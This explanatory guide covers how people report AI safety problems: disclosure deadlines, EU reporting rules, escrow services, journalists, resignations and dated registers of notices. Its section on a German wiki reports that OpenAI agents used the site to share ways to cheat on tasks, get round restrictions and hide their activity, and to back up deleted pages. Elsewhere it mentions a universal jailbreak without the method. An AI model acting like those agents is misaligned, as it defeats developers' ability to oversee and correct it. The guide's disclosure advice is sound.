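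The UK's AI Security Institute set itself three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research and exchange information. Investigating complaints is not among them, although the institute does find flaws through its own testing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reports that the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also publishes evaluations of models. Neither institute appears to offer the public a reporting form or a target time for replies. Someone who writes to either should treat the letter as information for its researchers and keep a separate notice open with the developer.

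### The 2024 proposal to route reports through government

Some findings concern what a model can do rather than something it does wrong. If a new model helps amateurs design a pathogen, the developer's usual remedies may not be enough, because someone else may soon train a model with the same ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early-warning system for such abilities, developed through interviews with 66 experts. The paper uses "dual-use capabilities" to mean abilities that seriously threaten security or public health but may also help defenders. Its examples include building biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

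Under the proposal, a finder would report the capability to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The finder could be the developer, a hired evaluator or an unaffiliated researcher. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agency that leads on that type of risk. That agency and others would prepare defences before the public learned of the capability.

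In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security. Over the following months, federal agencies use the model to find and patch weaknesses, so that when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

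The scenario goes smoothly partly because the developer itself reports the capability. An outside researcher might struggle to prove the capability without access to the unreleased model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up clear intake procedures for independent researchers. Their interviewees repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, a company afraid of liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure of its legal protection might report too little.

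Kolt and colleagues propose a related system in which developers report to government and share information on risks with independent experts and with other developers that share theirs. The system would cover near misses as well as actual harm, but it does not give outsiders who find problems a separate way to report them.

The full system that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2024 does not exist. Their plan built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Congress has not created the coordinator. Parts of the system exist elsewhere. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports from the public of critical safety incidents, which are events rather than capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among its members. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC.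 Carnegie Mellon University mentions recent federal calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but this would be narrower than the 2024 plan, which also covered biology and loss of control. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for an independent body to grade jailbreak reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and set a limited period of secrecy.

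### Why finders set publication dates

Before November 2000, CERT/CC had no fixed deadline for publishing the flaws reported to it. Cooper recalled a persistent belief that it knew about flaws but told only the vendors. By contrast, SecurityFocus, another security group, often published working attacks while it was still trying to reach the vendor. Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* that CERT/CC had settled on a compromise of publishing flaws after 45 days, even if no patch was ready. CERT/CC still uses this policy.

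CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It does not wait indefinitely because people who find vulnerabilities and see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to coerce the vendor into acting.

Other organisations choose different periods:

| Organisation | Time before publication | If the vendor doesn't answer |
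|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | Reminder, then publication |
| RCE Security | 45 days | Publication after 14 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days to fix the flaw or publish an advisory | – |

Unusually, RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* gives a silent vendor less time before publication than one that replies. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows far more time but lets VulnCheck give details to its own customers in the meantime. Those customers can then defend themselves while other users are unaware of the problem. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, sets a 90-day deadline.

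Most deadlines can change. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Retraining a model seems closest to the cases that get more time. A developer that explains why it needs until September and describes what it will do by then has a good case for an extension, but the finder has no reason to wait for a developer that has sent nothing.

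### Publishing the problem without the method

A finder can disclose a problem without publishing every detail. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* advise people who publish on their own after failing to reach a vendor to release, ideally, only enough information for users to understand the issue. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article names the company, the address, the month of the report and the kind of harm, but leaves out the jailbreak.

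How much detail to withhold depends on who could use it. The pharmacist can safely publish that her chatbot stops warning about a painkiller after forty messages, because the failure happens without an attack and users can protect themselves by starting a new conversation. For the leak of prescriptions, she could tell users to turn off the browsing agent until the developer fixes it, without publishing the hidden text.

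Even limited publication can help attackers a little, because they learn that a search will succeed. But withholding details makes it easier for a company to deny a claim, because nobody else can test it. CSET's *Securing AI* recommends that people who disclose flaws in machine-learning systems make a greater effort to supply working exploits, because these systems vary so much from user to user that defenders may otherwise be unable to tell whether a flaw affects them. It also recommends that disclosures do more to inform users. A finder can meet both aims by giving the exploit to the developer and a coordinator, and describing the symptoms to the public.

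### For and against fixed deadlines

Whoever sets a fixed deadline assumes that the company can fix the flaw in time. Changing a model's behaviour often takes longer than changing ordinary software, and Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. A jailbreak may also be a paragraph that anyone can copy, so publishing it lets people with no technical skill use it. A developer that has released a model's weights for download can't recall the copies.

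Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a filter may take weeks even where retraining takes a year. But they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. This weakens both sides' arguments, because keeping one method secret and forcing a company to block it by a certain date both achieve less if many others are easy to find.

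Keeping a vulnerability secret also has dangers. SC Media cites EternalBlue, a way of attacking Windows that the US National Security Agency kept to itself for years. After it leaked in 2017, attackers used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Microsoft had released a patch shortly before the leak, but many of the victims had not installed it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, so publishing after a fix is safer for such a model than it was for Windows.

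The strongest reason for a deadline is that without one, a developer loses nothing by staying silent and may even save money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' concern that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone prove negligence, and infer that developers have a perverse incentive not to acknowledge jailbreak reports. They have no evidence that xAI reasoned this way about the October report, and an overloaded or badly run mailbox would explain the lack of a reply equally well. In either case, a publication date gives the developer a reason to stop ignoring the mailbox.

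RCE Security's use of two periods could also work well for AI. A company that needs a year to retrain a model can still reply within two weeks, so the sender can set a short deadline for a reply and a longer, negotiable one for publishing details. If no reply arrives by the first deadline, she can contact a coordinator or publish a limited description. She should withhold a dangerous method until there is a fix or a clear public need to disclose it, even if the company never replies. An employee also has to check that the law protects her, because reaching a coordinator's publication date does not meet the legal conditions for a protected public disclosure.

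### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, sets binding deadlines for manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities to the authorities, but not to reply to whoever found them. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to report it through a single EU platform. *Policy Pulse* lists three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure.

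Suppose the chatbot's developer learns at 9 a.m. on 5 October that thieves are using hidden text to steal prescriptions. It must send the warning by 9 a.m. on 6 October and the notification by 9 a.m. on 8 October. If it has a fix ready on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. An outsider's notice could start the 24-hour period for the warning if it contains reliable evidence of real attacks, which is a good reason to put that evidence in the opening lines. If the pharmacist has only shown that an attack is possible, this rule doesn't require the developer to report it.

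*Policy Pulse* also advised manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and a reporting channel ready by September 2026. The Act does not require manufacturers to operate a coordinated disclosure policy or publish a contact address for vulnerability reports until 11 December 2027, when most of its other duties begin. The requirement should help with the many AI vendors that have no reporting channel, but the Act sets no deadline for replying to people who report vulnerabilities.

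The Act also has limited reach for AI. A chatbot's phone app probably counts as a product under the Act, together with the remote processing it depends on, but a chatbot available only on a website may not. The Act concerns weaknesses that a cyberattacker could exploit, so it would not cover a chatbot that simply gives a patient the wrong dose.

### Information escrow

All these routes require someone to come forward first. An employee who thinks she is the only witness may decide that the risk is too great, while three colleagues separately make the same decision. Information escrow tries to solve this by letting people come forward together. Each person deposits a dated report, which stays sealed until somebody else deposits a matching one. The service then opens the reports or puts the people in touch.

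Callisto, an American non-profit, built a system that matches survivors of sexual assault who identify the same perpetrator. Survivors enter details that identify the perpetrator, and the system encrypts them. When two survivors identify the same person, Callisto puts each of them in touch with a counsellor who explains the legal options. Psst.org, which began in 2024, applies a similar idea to people who work in technology. They can leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and Psst.org's lawyers can connect people with related concerns.

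The benefit depends on how much more willing people are to report when promised that they won't be the only one. Suppose four contractors have each noticed that nobody reviews monitoring alerts at weekends. If each has a 25% chance of making a deposit, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is about 26%. If each has a 60% chance, it rises to 82%. At 25%, there is also a 42% chance that exactly one contractor makes a deposit, in which case the report stays sealed and nobody is warned.

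Matching reports is harder for AI safety than for assault. Callisto can compare an exact identifier, such as a perpetrator's phone number, but two contractors might describe the same AI safety problem differently, one as "unread alerts" and the other as "missing weekend reviewers". Either a person has to read the deposits, or the form needs fixed fields for the company, the system and the policy at issue. Having a person read them allows better matches, but the reports are then no longer fully sealed.

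The company has received nothing when a concern is deposited in escrow, so the deposit is not yet a notice and the company's silence has no meaning. A depositor should not assume that the deposit starts any legal time limit for a reply. Escrow suits a non-urgent concern about a pattern that several people may have seen, such as months of skipped reviews. Someone who believes a dangerous model will go on sale on Friday should write to the company or an authority now.

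## Taking a concern to journalists and the public

The sender of a safety concern can take it to a newsroom, which will check it, or publish it in an open letter or resignation statement, with no check required. A reporter cannot change a model or give a company orders, but she is working on a story, and companies sometimes answer her questions before they reply to the sender. OpenAI told GeekWire what it had concluded about Shane Jones's report on DALL·E 3 while Jones was still waiting for a reply.

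### From tip to story

Suppose the contractor who believes nobody reviews her client's monitoring alerts at weekends wrote to the client in June, sent a reminder in July and has had no answer. In September, after getting advice on whether the law protects her, she contacts a reporter who covers AI.

The reporter will first ask the contractor who she is, how she knows and why she is telling a newspaper. The Associated Press, an American news agency, tells reporters who keep a source's name out of a story to describe the source's motive when it is relevant. If the contractor is in a pay dispute with the client, she should mention it now. The client's spokesperson will probably bring it up, even though it doesn't make her account false.

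The contractor's documents are the weekend rota, her notice from June and a few screenshots of unopened alerts. When a story depends on leaked documents, AP expects its reporters to explain, as far as possible, how they obtained them.

The reporter then looks for a second source. AP routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. A colleague who heard about the alerts from the contractor doesn't count as independent, but one who worked other weekends and saw the same thing does. Many true accounts probably fail at this step, because only two or three people may have been able to see the problem.

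A specialist may also need to look at the evidence. For example, an engineer might point out that an alert marked "unopened" in one tool could have a reviewer's notes in another.

An editor decides whether all this is enough to run the story. According to an AP memo in Poynter's *Romenesko Memos*, the reporter's manager must know who an anonymous source is and keep the name confidential too, so the contractor is trusting at least two people. APM Reports, an American public radio investigations team, doesn't pay sources, and it has its reporters make clear to them, if necessary, that editors and producers make the editorial decisions. After the company has had a chance to comment, the story may or may not run, and the contractor can't veto that decision.

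Most tips never get past the first step, and most senders hear nothing. A reporter may have hundreds of unread messages, may believe the tip but see no way to confirm it, or may already be working on the story and not want a stranger to know. These reasons have little to do with whether the concern is sound. Suppose half of all tips are sound, and a newsroom answers 5% of the sound ones and 1% of the others. Then 49% of the unanswered tips are sound, so a sender learns almost nothing from silence about whether the concern is sound.

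### Agreeing terms and protecting the source

Before a source tells a reporter something, the two should agree on how the reporter may use it. "On the record" means the reporter may publish it with the source's name. "On background" usually means she may publish it under an agreed description, such as "a contractor who worked on monitoring". "Off the record" means she may not publish it, but she may try to confirm it elsewhere unless they agree otherwise. People use the last two terms loosely, so it is safer to spell out the arrangement. AP's reporters assume an interview is on the record unless the source negotiates conditions at the start, so a source can't count on withdrawing a remark afterwards.

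An agreed description can give her away. If only three contractors work weekends, "a weekend contractor" narrows the search to three people.

Anonymity also limits what a source can usefully say. The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report. It could use a statement like "Nobody opened the alerts on 16 May", but not an opinion like "this company is reckless".

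Source protection is a promise by the reporter and her editors to keep a source's name secret, and the law gives them some help in keeping it. In Britain, section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 lets journalists withhold a source's identity unless a court finds disclosure necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. Most American states protect journalists' sources to some degree, but protection in the federal courts is weaker.

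An employer can still search its own records for a journalist's source. In 2017 the Intercept, an American news site, showed the US government a leaked intelligence report to check it. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it, found that six people had done so, and searched those people's work computers. One of them, Reality Winner, had used hers to e-mail the Intercept about a podcast, so investigators could identify her without the journalists naming her.

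The contractor should therefore keep all contact with the reporter off her work laptop, phone and network, and shouldn't search for the reporter's name on them. Files carry metadata, which is information about the file such as who wrote it, when it was last edited or where a photo was taken. Removing the metadata doesn't remove the company's log of who opened the file, and some companies give each reader a slightly different copy to trace leaks. Describing a document to the reporter is often safer than sending it.

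### The request for comment

Before publication the reporter writes to the company. Her message might read:

> I am preparing a story for Thursday that will say nobody reviewed your model's safety alerts on three weekends in May, although your framework of 2 March promises review within 24 hours. My sources are internal records and people with direct knowledge. Did anyone review those alerts, and when? Please reply by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. If you need longer to check your logs, tell me how long.

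The reporter's request for comment is a separate notice, and it may be the first one that a senior person reads. But it goes to the press office, whose job is to answer the reporter, and it may never reach the engineers. A statement to the newspaper doesn't show that the company has opened a ticket, so the contractor's notice from June remains open.

News organisations treat requesting comment as an obligation. Reuters' *Standards & Values* includes "Seek fair comment" among its ten hallmarks, and AP (2024) requires "a real effort" to get a response from anyone a story shows in a negative light. Under the BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply, a reporter may describe the evidence and allegations without handing over the evidence itself, as long as the subject can understand them and respond. The BBC also recognises that telling the subject more may endanger a source, which is why the message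 above mentions "internal records" and not a rota.

No general rule sets how long journalists must wait for a reply, and the BBC sets no minimum. A guide for student media from QMSU, the students' union at Queen Mary University of London, suggests at least 48 hours unless there is a pressing need to publish, though a student guide carries limited authority. Two days seems fair for asking a company whether it received a letter, but short for asking whether a model fails once in a hundred tries, since the company would need to run the test. Effort also matters, and in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*, Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists advises reporters to be able to show "five earnest attempts" with an uncooperative subject.

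The wording that a reporter chooses afterwards is a compressed record of the correspondence.

| Wording | What happened | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to comment | Someone replied but would not discuss it | Whether the claim is true |
| Did not respond by the deadline | The request reached a working address and no answer came in time | Whether anyone read it |
| Did not immediately respond | The story went out soon after the request | Whether an answer came later |
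| Could not be reached | The reporter found no route that worked | Whether the subject knows about the story |

"Declined to comment" is better wording than "refused to comment". According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best practice*, "refused" implies a duty to speak to the press, which nobody has. Journalists' requests also increasingly meet with hostility or silence (MacMillan, 2025, *The right of (no) reply*), whatever the merits of the story.

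### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, about an incident that OpenAI had not made public. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had been working with Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers to search the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, the agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

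The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. The visits are the strongest of these clues, because anybody can pick a username and Azure has many customers. Reuters also quoted outside academics from King's College London and Cambridge. One of them, Lukasz Olejnik, considered the agents' tampering with the website a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

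Reuters also had sources inside or close to OpenAI. Two said company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Four said some investigators wanted to look more widely at what the agents had been doing, but others, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

OpenAI's main answer to the request for comment was that it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report that Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it. This is a reasonable complaint about the technical findings, and Reuters could perhaps have shared more. But by Thursday OpenAI had seen enough to dispute the word "hacking". If its officials had known about the wiki for weeks, it also didn't need the report to confirm that the incident had happened.

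OpenAI acknowledged the agents' misuse of a German wiki on Saturday 5 September, a day after the story. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer a message asking what it had known and why it had waited. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly supports the claim about standards. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines of five days for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly.

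Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported for Fortune that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it received it. OpenAI may have told the regulator well before the public, or only after the story was published, so calling the incident "undisclosed" may be inaccurate.

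Reuters describes no earlier report from the researchers to OpenAI's safety or security teams, so this is not a case of an unanswered notice from them either. A written inquiry from two members of Congress comes closer. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar incidents, and that the company refused to answer.

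### An open letter to Google DeepMind

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures. It is more specific than most open letters. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing, including how governments and other outsiders take part. The signatories complained that the company released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and that the short document it published a month later gave no substantive detail about external testing.

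They asked Google to do three things:

- treat any model that the public can use as "deployed", even if Google labels it experimental;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they do it.

Google could answer each of these questions with a yes or a no. The letter also accuses Google of having "refused" to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. "Refused" is fairer here than usual because Google had publicly promised that kind of openness.

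The signatories ended the letter by saying they awaited a response, but set no deadline. PauseAI UK's page with the letter includes no reply from Google, though Google may have answered the signatories privately or through the press.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*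 reports that he urged colleagues across the industry to demand different conditions, and suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances.

AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment and that Coxon didn't respond to AP's messages.

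The fullest reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a post on X the next day, he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply fully addresses the warning, but he gave the probability as his own view, so the record should list it as a response from a senior employee, with a separate entry for the company's own answer.

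Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The proposal addresses Coxon's worry about the race, but it may have had other causes, including the summer's incidents.

David Robinson, OpenAI's former Safety Transparency Lead, published his reasons for leaving in the Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped draft the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches. He criticized the company's culture of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear, and argued that systems this powerful need the layers of redundancy and slow planning used at a nuclear plant or a busy airport. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for this,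 but found it nearly impossible at the company's pace.

In a statement quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI responded that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down. The statement does not mention either of Robinson's two requests, which were for safety experts from other dangerous industries and for new science on controlling autonomous systems.

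Both men gave the companies less to check than the contractor did by asking about three weekends in May. A general warning can still be right and come from someone knowledgeable, but a company can answer it with a general statement that nobody can disprove.

### Gains and costs

The wiki story had results within days. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later and on 16 September published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. Any employee can now flag a case for review, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The wiki incident would probably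 have counted as complex.

Publicity also led other people to investigate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites that the agents had used. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own systems, which a private e-mail to OpenAI would not have prompted it to do. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found unauthorised edits, nearly all on test pages, and heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May.

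Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His departure led other former AI employees to speak publicly, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. He testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

The drawback of going public is that the story loses accuracy as others retell it. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web about 18,000. Those figures may count different things, but other changes are clear errors. Of the two machine-written entries on the case in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack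 German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. Reuters' sources described resistance to a wider investigation, but Nolan, retelling the story, wrote that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet, which is a more serious accusation. Financial Express presented Hubinger's personal estimate as a warning from Anthropic. A sender can limit such distortion by publishing her own dated text and linking to it, so that anyone can compare the retelling with the original.

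An employee who goes public may also lose access. If she resigns, she can no longer see what the company does next. Outside evaluators face a milder form of this problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, and set the terms of their review. The review covered roughly one week, and OpenAI gave the researchers a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they can press a company against the risk of losing access. The researchers who found the wiki did not depend on OpenAI for access because they worked from public pages and server logs.

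## Dated registers of notices

A notice register is a dated list of notices, with the recipients, reminders, replies and outcomes of each. Anyone who sees a good register can use it to check a claim such as "the company took three months to answer". The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could point to dated page edits, but someone whose only evidence is her own correspondence has to build a similar record herself. She can keep it in a spreadsheet, while some public bodies keep registers of thousands of reports.

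### The fields

| Field | What to enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A short code that never changes | Nobody confuses the notice with a later one |
| Recipient and channel | The company and the exact address or form | A press office and a safety team are different recipients |
| Date sent | The day, and the time zone if it matters | Every day count starts here |
| Proof of delivery | A ticket number, server record or postal receipt | A missing reply means little if nothing arrived |
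| Summary | One or two neutral sentences | Readers can judge whether a reply deals with the concern |
| Reply date | The date that the notice asked for | A company can't miss a date it never had |
| Reminders | The date and channel of each | One lost message no longer explains the lack of a reply |
| Replies | The date, the writer's role and the type of reply | An acknowledgement doesn't pass for an answer |
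| Status | One label from a fixed list | Readers can count and compare entries |
| Last checked | The last day someone looked for a reply | "No reply" is only known to be true up to that day |
| Corrections | The old wording, the new wording and the date | Readers can see what changed and when |

The replies and the status need separate fields because one can change without the other. A fixed list of statuses also stops the keeper from describing the same situation as "stonewalled" in one row and "awaiting news" in another.

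### From first notice to late reply

The user who reported that Tern Assistant sends invitations without asking wrote to the company on 11 June 2026 and requested an answer by 1 July. His entry might develop like this, with the day he sent the notice as day 0:

| Date | Day | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 0 | Notice sent; automatic reply with a ticket number | Acknowledged by machine |
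| 24 June | 13 | Reminder sent, quoting the ticket number | Acknowledged by machine |
| 1 July | 20 | Requested reply date | Unanswered at the end of the day |
| 3 July | 22 | User publishes his description on his blog | Unanswered |
| 6 August | 56 | An employee writes that she has passed the report to the calendar team | Acknowledged by a person, still unanswered |
| 1 September | 82 | The company reports that it saw the fault in 5 of 20 attempts and has added a confirmation step | Resolved, 62 days after the requested date |
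| 4 September | 85 | Correction: the company had sent a question on 29 June (day 18) | Resolved, entry corrected |

On 1 September, the employee mentions that a colleague had asked the sender which browser he was using. The sender searches his office's spam quarantine and finds the question there. It neither accepted nor disputed his report, so "no substantive response by 1 July" is still true. But somebody had read the notice and was waiting for his answer, so his own spam filter caused part of the 62-day delay. He adds the question to the register with the date he found it, and posts the same correction on his blog. He leaves the older lines unchanged so that readers can later understand why he published on 3 July.

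The table counts calendar days. If the company promises a reply in business days, the register should count business days as well. For example, three business days after Thursday 11 June is Tuesday 16 June, which is day 5 in the table.

### Proving that a report existed

Anyone can type an old date into a spreadsheet, so a sender may need other proof that she wrote her report before an accident. If she doesn't want to publish the report yet, she can publish a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. When she releases the report, anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

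She should add a long random value to the report before computing the hash. Otherwise, somebody who roughly knows the contents can hash guesses until one matches. If the pharmacist's report about dangerous doses followed a template with 20 possible chatbots, 200 medicines and 100 conversation lengths, there would be 400,000 possible versions, which a laptop could try in about a second. A 128-bit random value multiplies the number of guesses by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. She has to keep both the random value and the exact file, because even a change to the line endings will change the hash.

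The hash also needs a date that she doesn't control. She could print it in a newspaper, or send it to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. Some services record hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger. These methods show that the text existed by a certain date, but not that she wrote it, that it is true, or that she sent it to anyone.

A sender could cheat by hashing ten contradictory warnings and later revealing only the one that came true. To rule this out, she can number her hashes in a public list as she makes them and eventually reveal every text, including the ones that turned out wrong.

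Dates in a private file prove very little, because the owner can change the computer's clock or edit the date. Git, which programmers use to track the history of their files, also lets a user put any date on a change and rewrite earlier changes. But it gives each saved version an identifier that depends on that version's contents and on all the versions before it. If a sender keeps her register in Git and timestamps the latest identifier every month, she can't secretly alter older entries, because the new identifiers wouldn't match the timestamped ones.

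### Proving delivery

Proof of delivery has to come from the recipient's side. When a company's mail server accepts a message, it returns a code that the sender's mail provider can log. The company's filters may still quarantine the message, or it may land in a shared mailbox that nobody opens. A signed receipt for a registered letter likewise shows only that someone in the post room took the envelope.

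An automatic reply is better evidence, because many companies' mail systems add a cryptographic signature, known as DKIM, to outgoing messages. A valid signature shows that a system authorised to sign for the company's domain sent the reply, and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. If the reply quotes the notice's subject line, it also connects the two messages. An automatic reply doesn't show that a person has read the notice. Some companies use an outside help-desk service that signs with its own domain, which weakens the link to the company.

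The sender should save the original message file, because a screenshot has no signature to check and forwarding usually breaks the signature. Companies sometimes replace their signing keys, so she should also save the public key while it is still online. For a web form with no automatic reply, a dated screenshot of the confirmation page may be the only record she can get.

### Project Zero's list of reports

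Project Zero, the Google team with the 90-day deadline, also keeps a public register. The team states the deadline in its first message to the vendor (Google Project Zero, 2019). If users get a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90. A vendor can get 14 more days if it commits to shipping a fix in that time.

By 29 July 2025 the team had set this deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed under deadline, including those fixed during the 14-day extension. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since the team introduced the extension in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. These fix rates would be a poor guide to how often companies answer e-mails from strangers, since few strangers have Google's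 reputation or can credibly threaten to publish.

When a vendor refuses to fix a bug, Project Zero makes the report public with the label "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. Readers can tell a refusal from a missed deadline and judge the reasons.

Until 2025, outsiders learned of a vulnerability report by Google's Project Zero only when the team published the details. On 29 July that year, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team lists each report within about a week of making it. The list gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but leaves out technical details that might help an attacker. The team mainly wants companies that build on other firms' software, such as phone makers that use another firm's chips, to know that a fix should be on its way. After questions from a news site, Google clarified that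 the week isn't a strict limit, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the trial, because entries that give no severity may alarm people and Google is not neutral when it lists flaws in its competitors' products. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed 44 reports within their deadlines, 33 of them to Apple. But of the six reports past their deadlines, five concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest had been waiting for 231 days. The team evidently doesn't hide Google's delays, although the list doesn't show whether the team looks for bugs in rival products more often.

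Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) is a careful register, but it contains an impossible date ("2025-08-014"), one report entered twice, and a fix time of 98 days where the dates are 90 days apart. Three reports are dated one day earlier than in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the first edition of the list. Time zones may explain the change, but the register has no corrections field, so a reader can notice it only by finding an old copy.

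### The Zero Day Initiative's pending advisories

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, acquires vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. Its disclosure policy sets a timetable for contacting vendors that don't answer. If a vendor hasn't acknowledged the first message after five business days, staff try again. After another five business days they may ask an intermediary to make contact, and fifteen business days after the first message they may publish. A vendor that does answer gets 120 days to fix the flaw. If it can't or won't, the programme plans to publish a summary of their correspondence, which is more than most registers provide.

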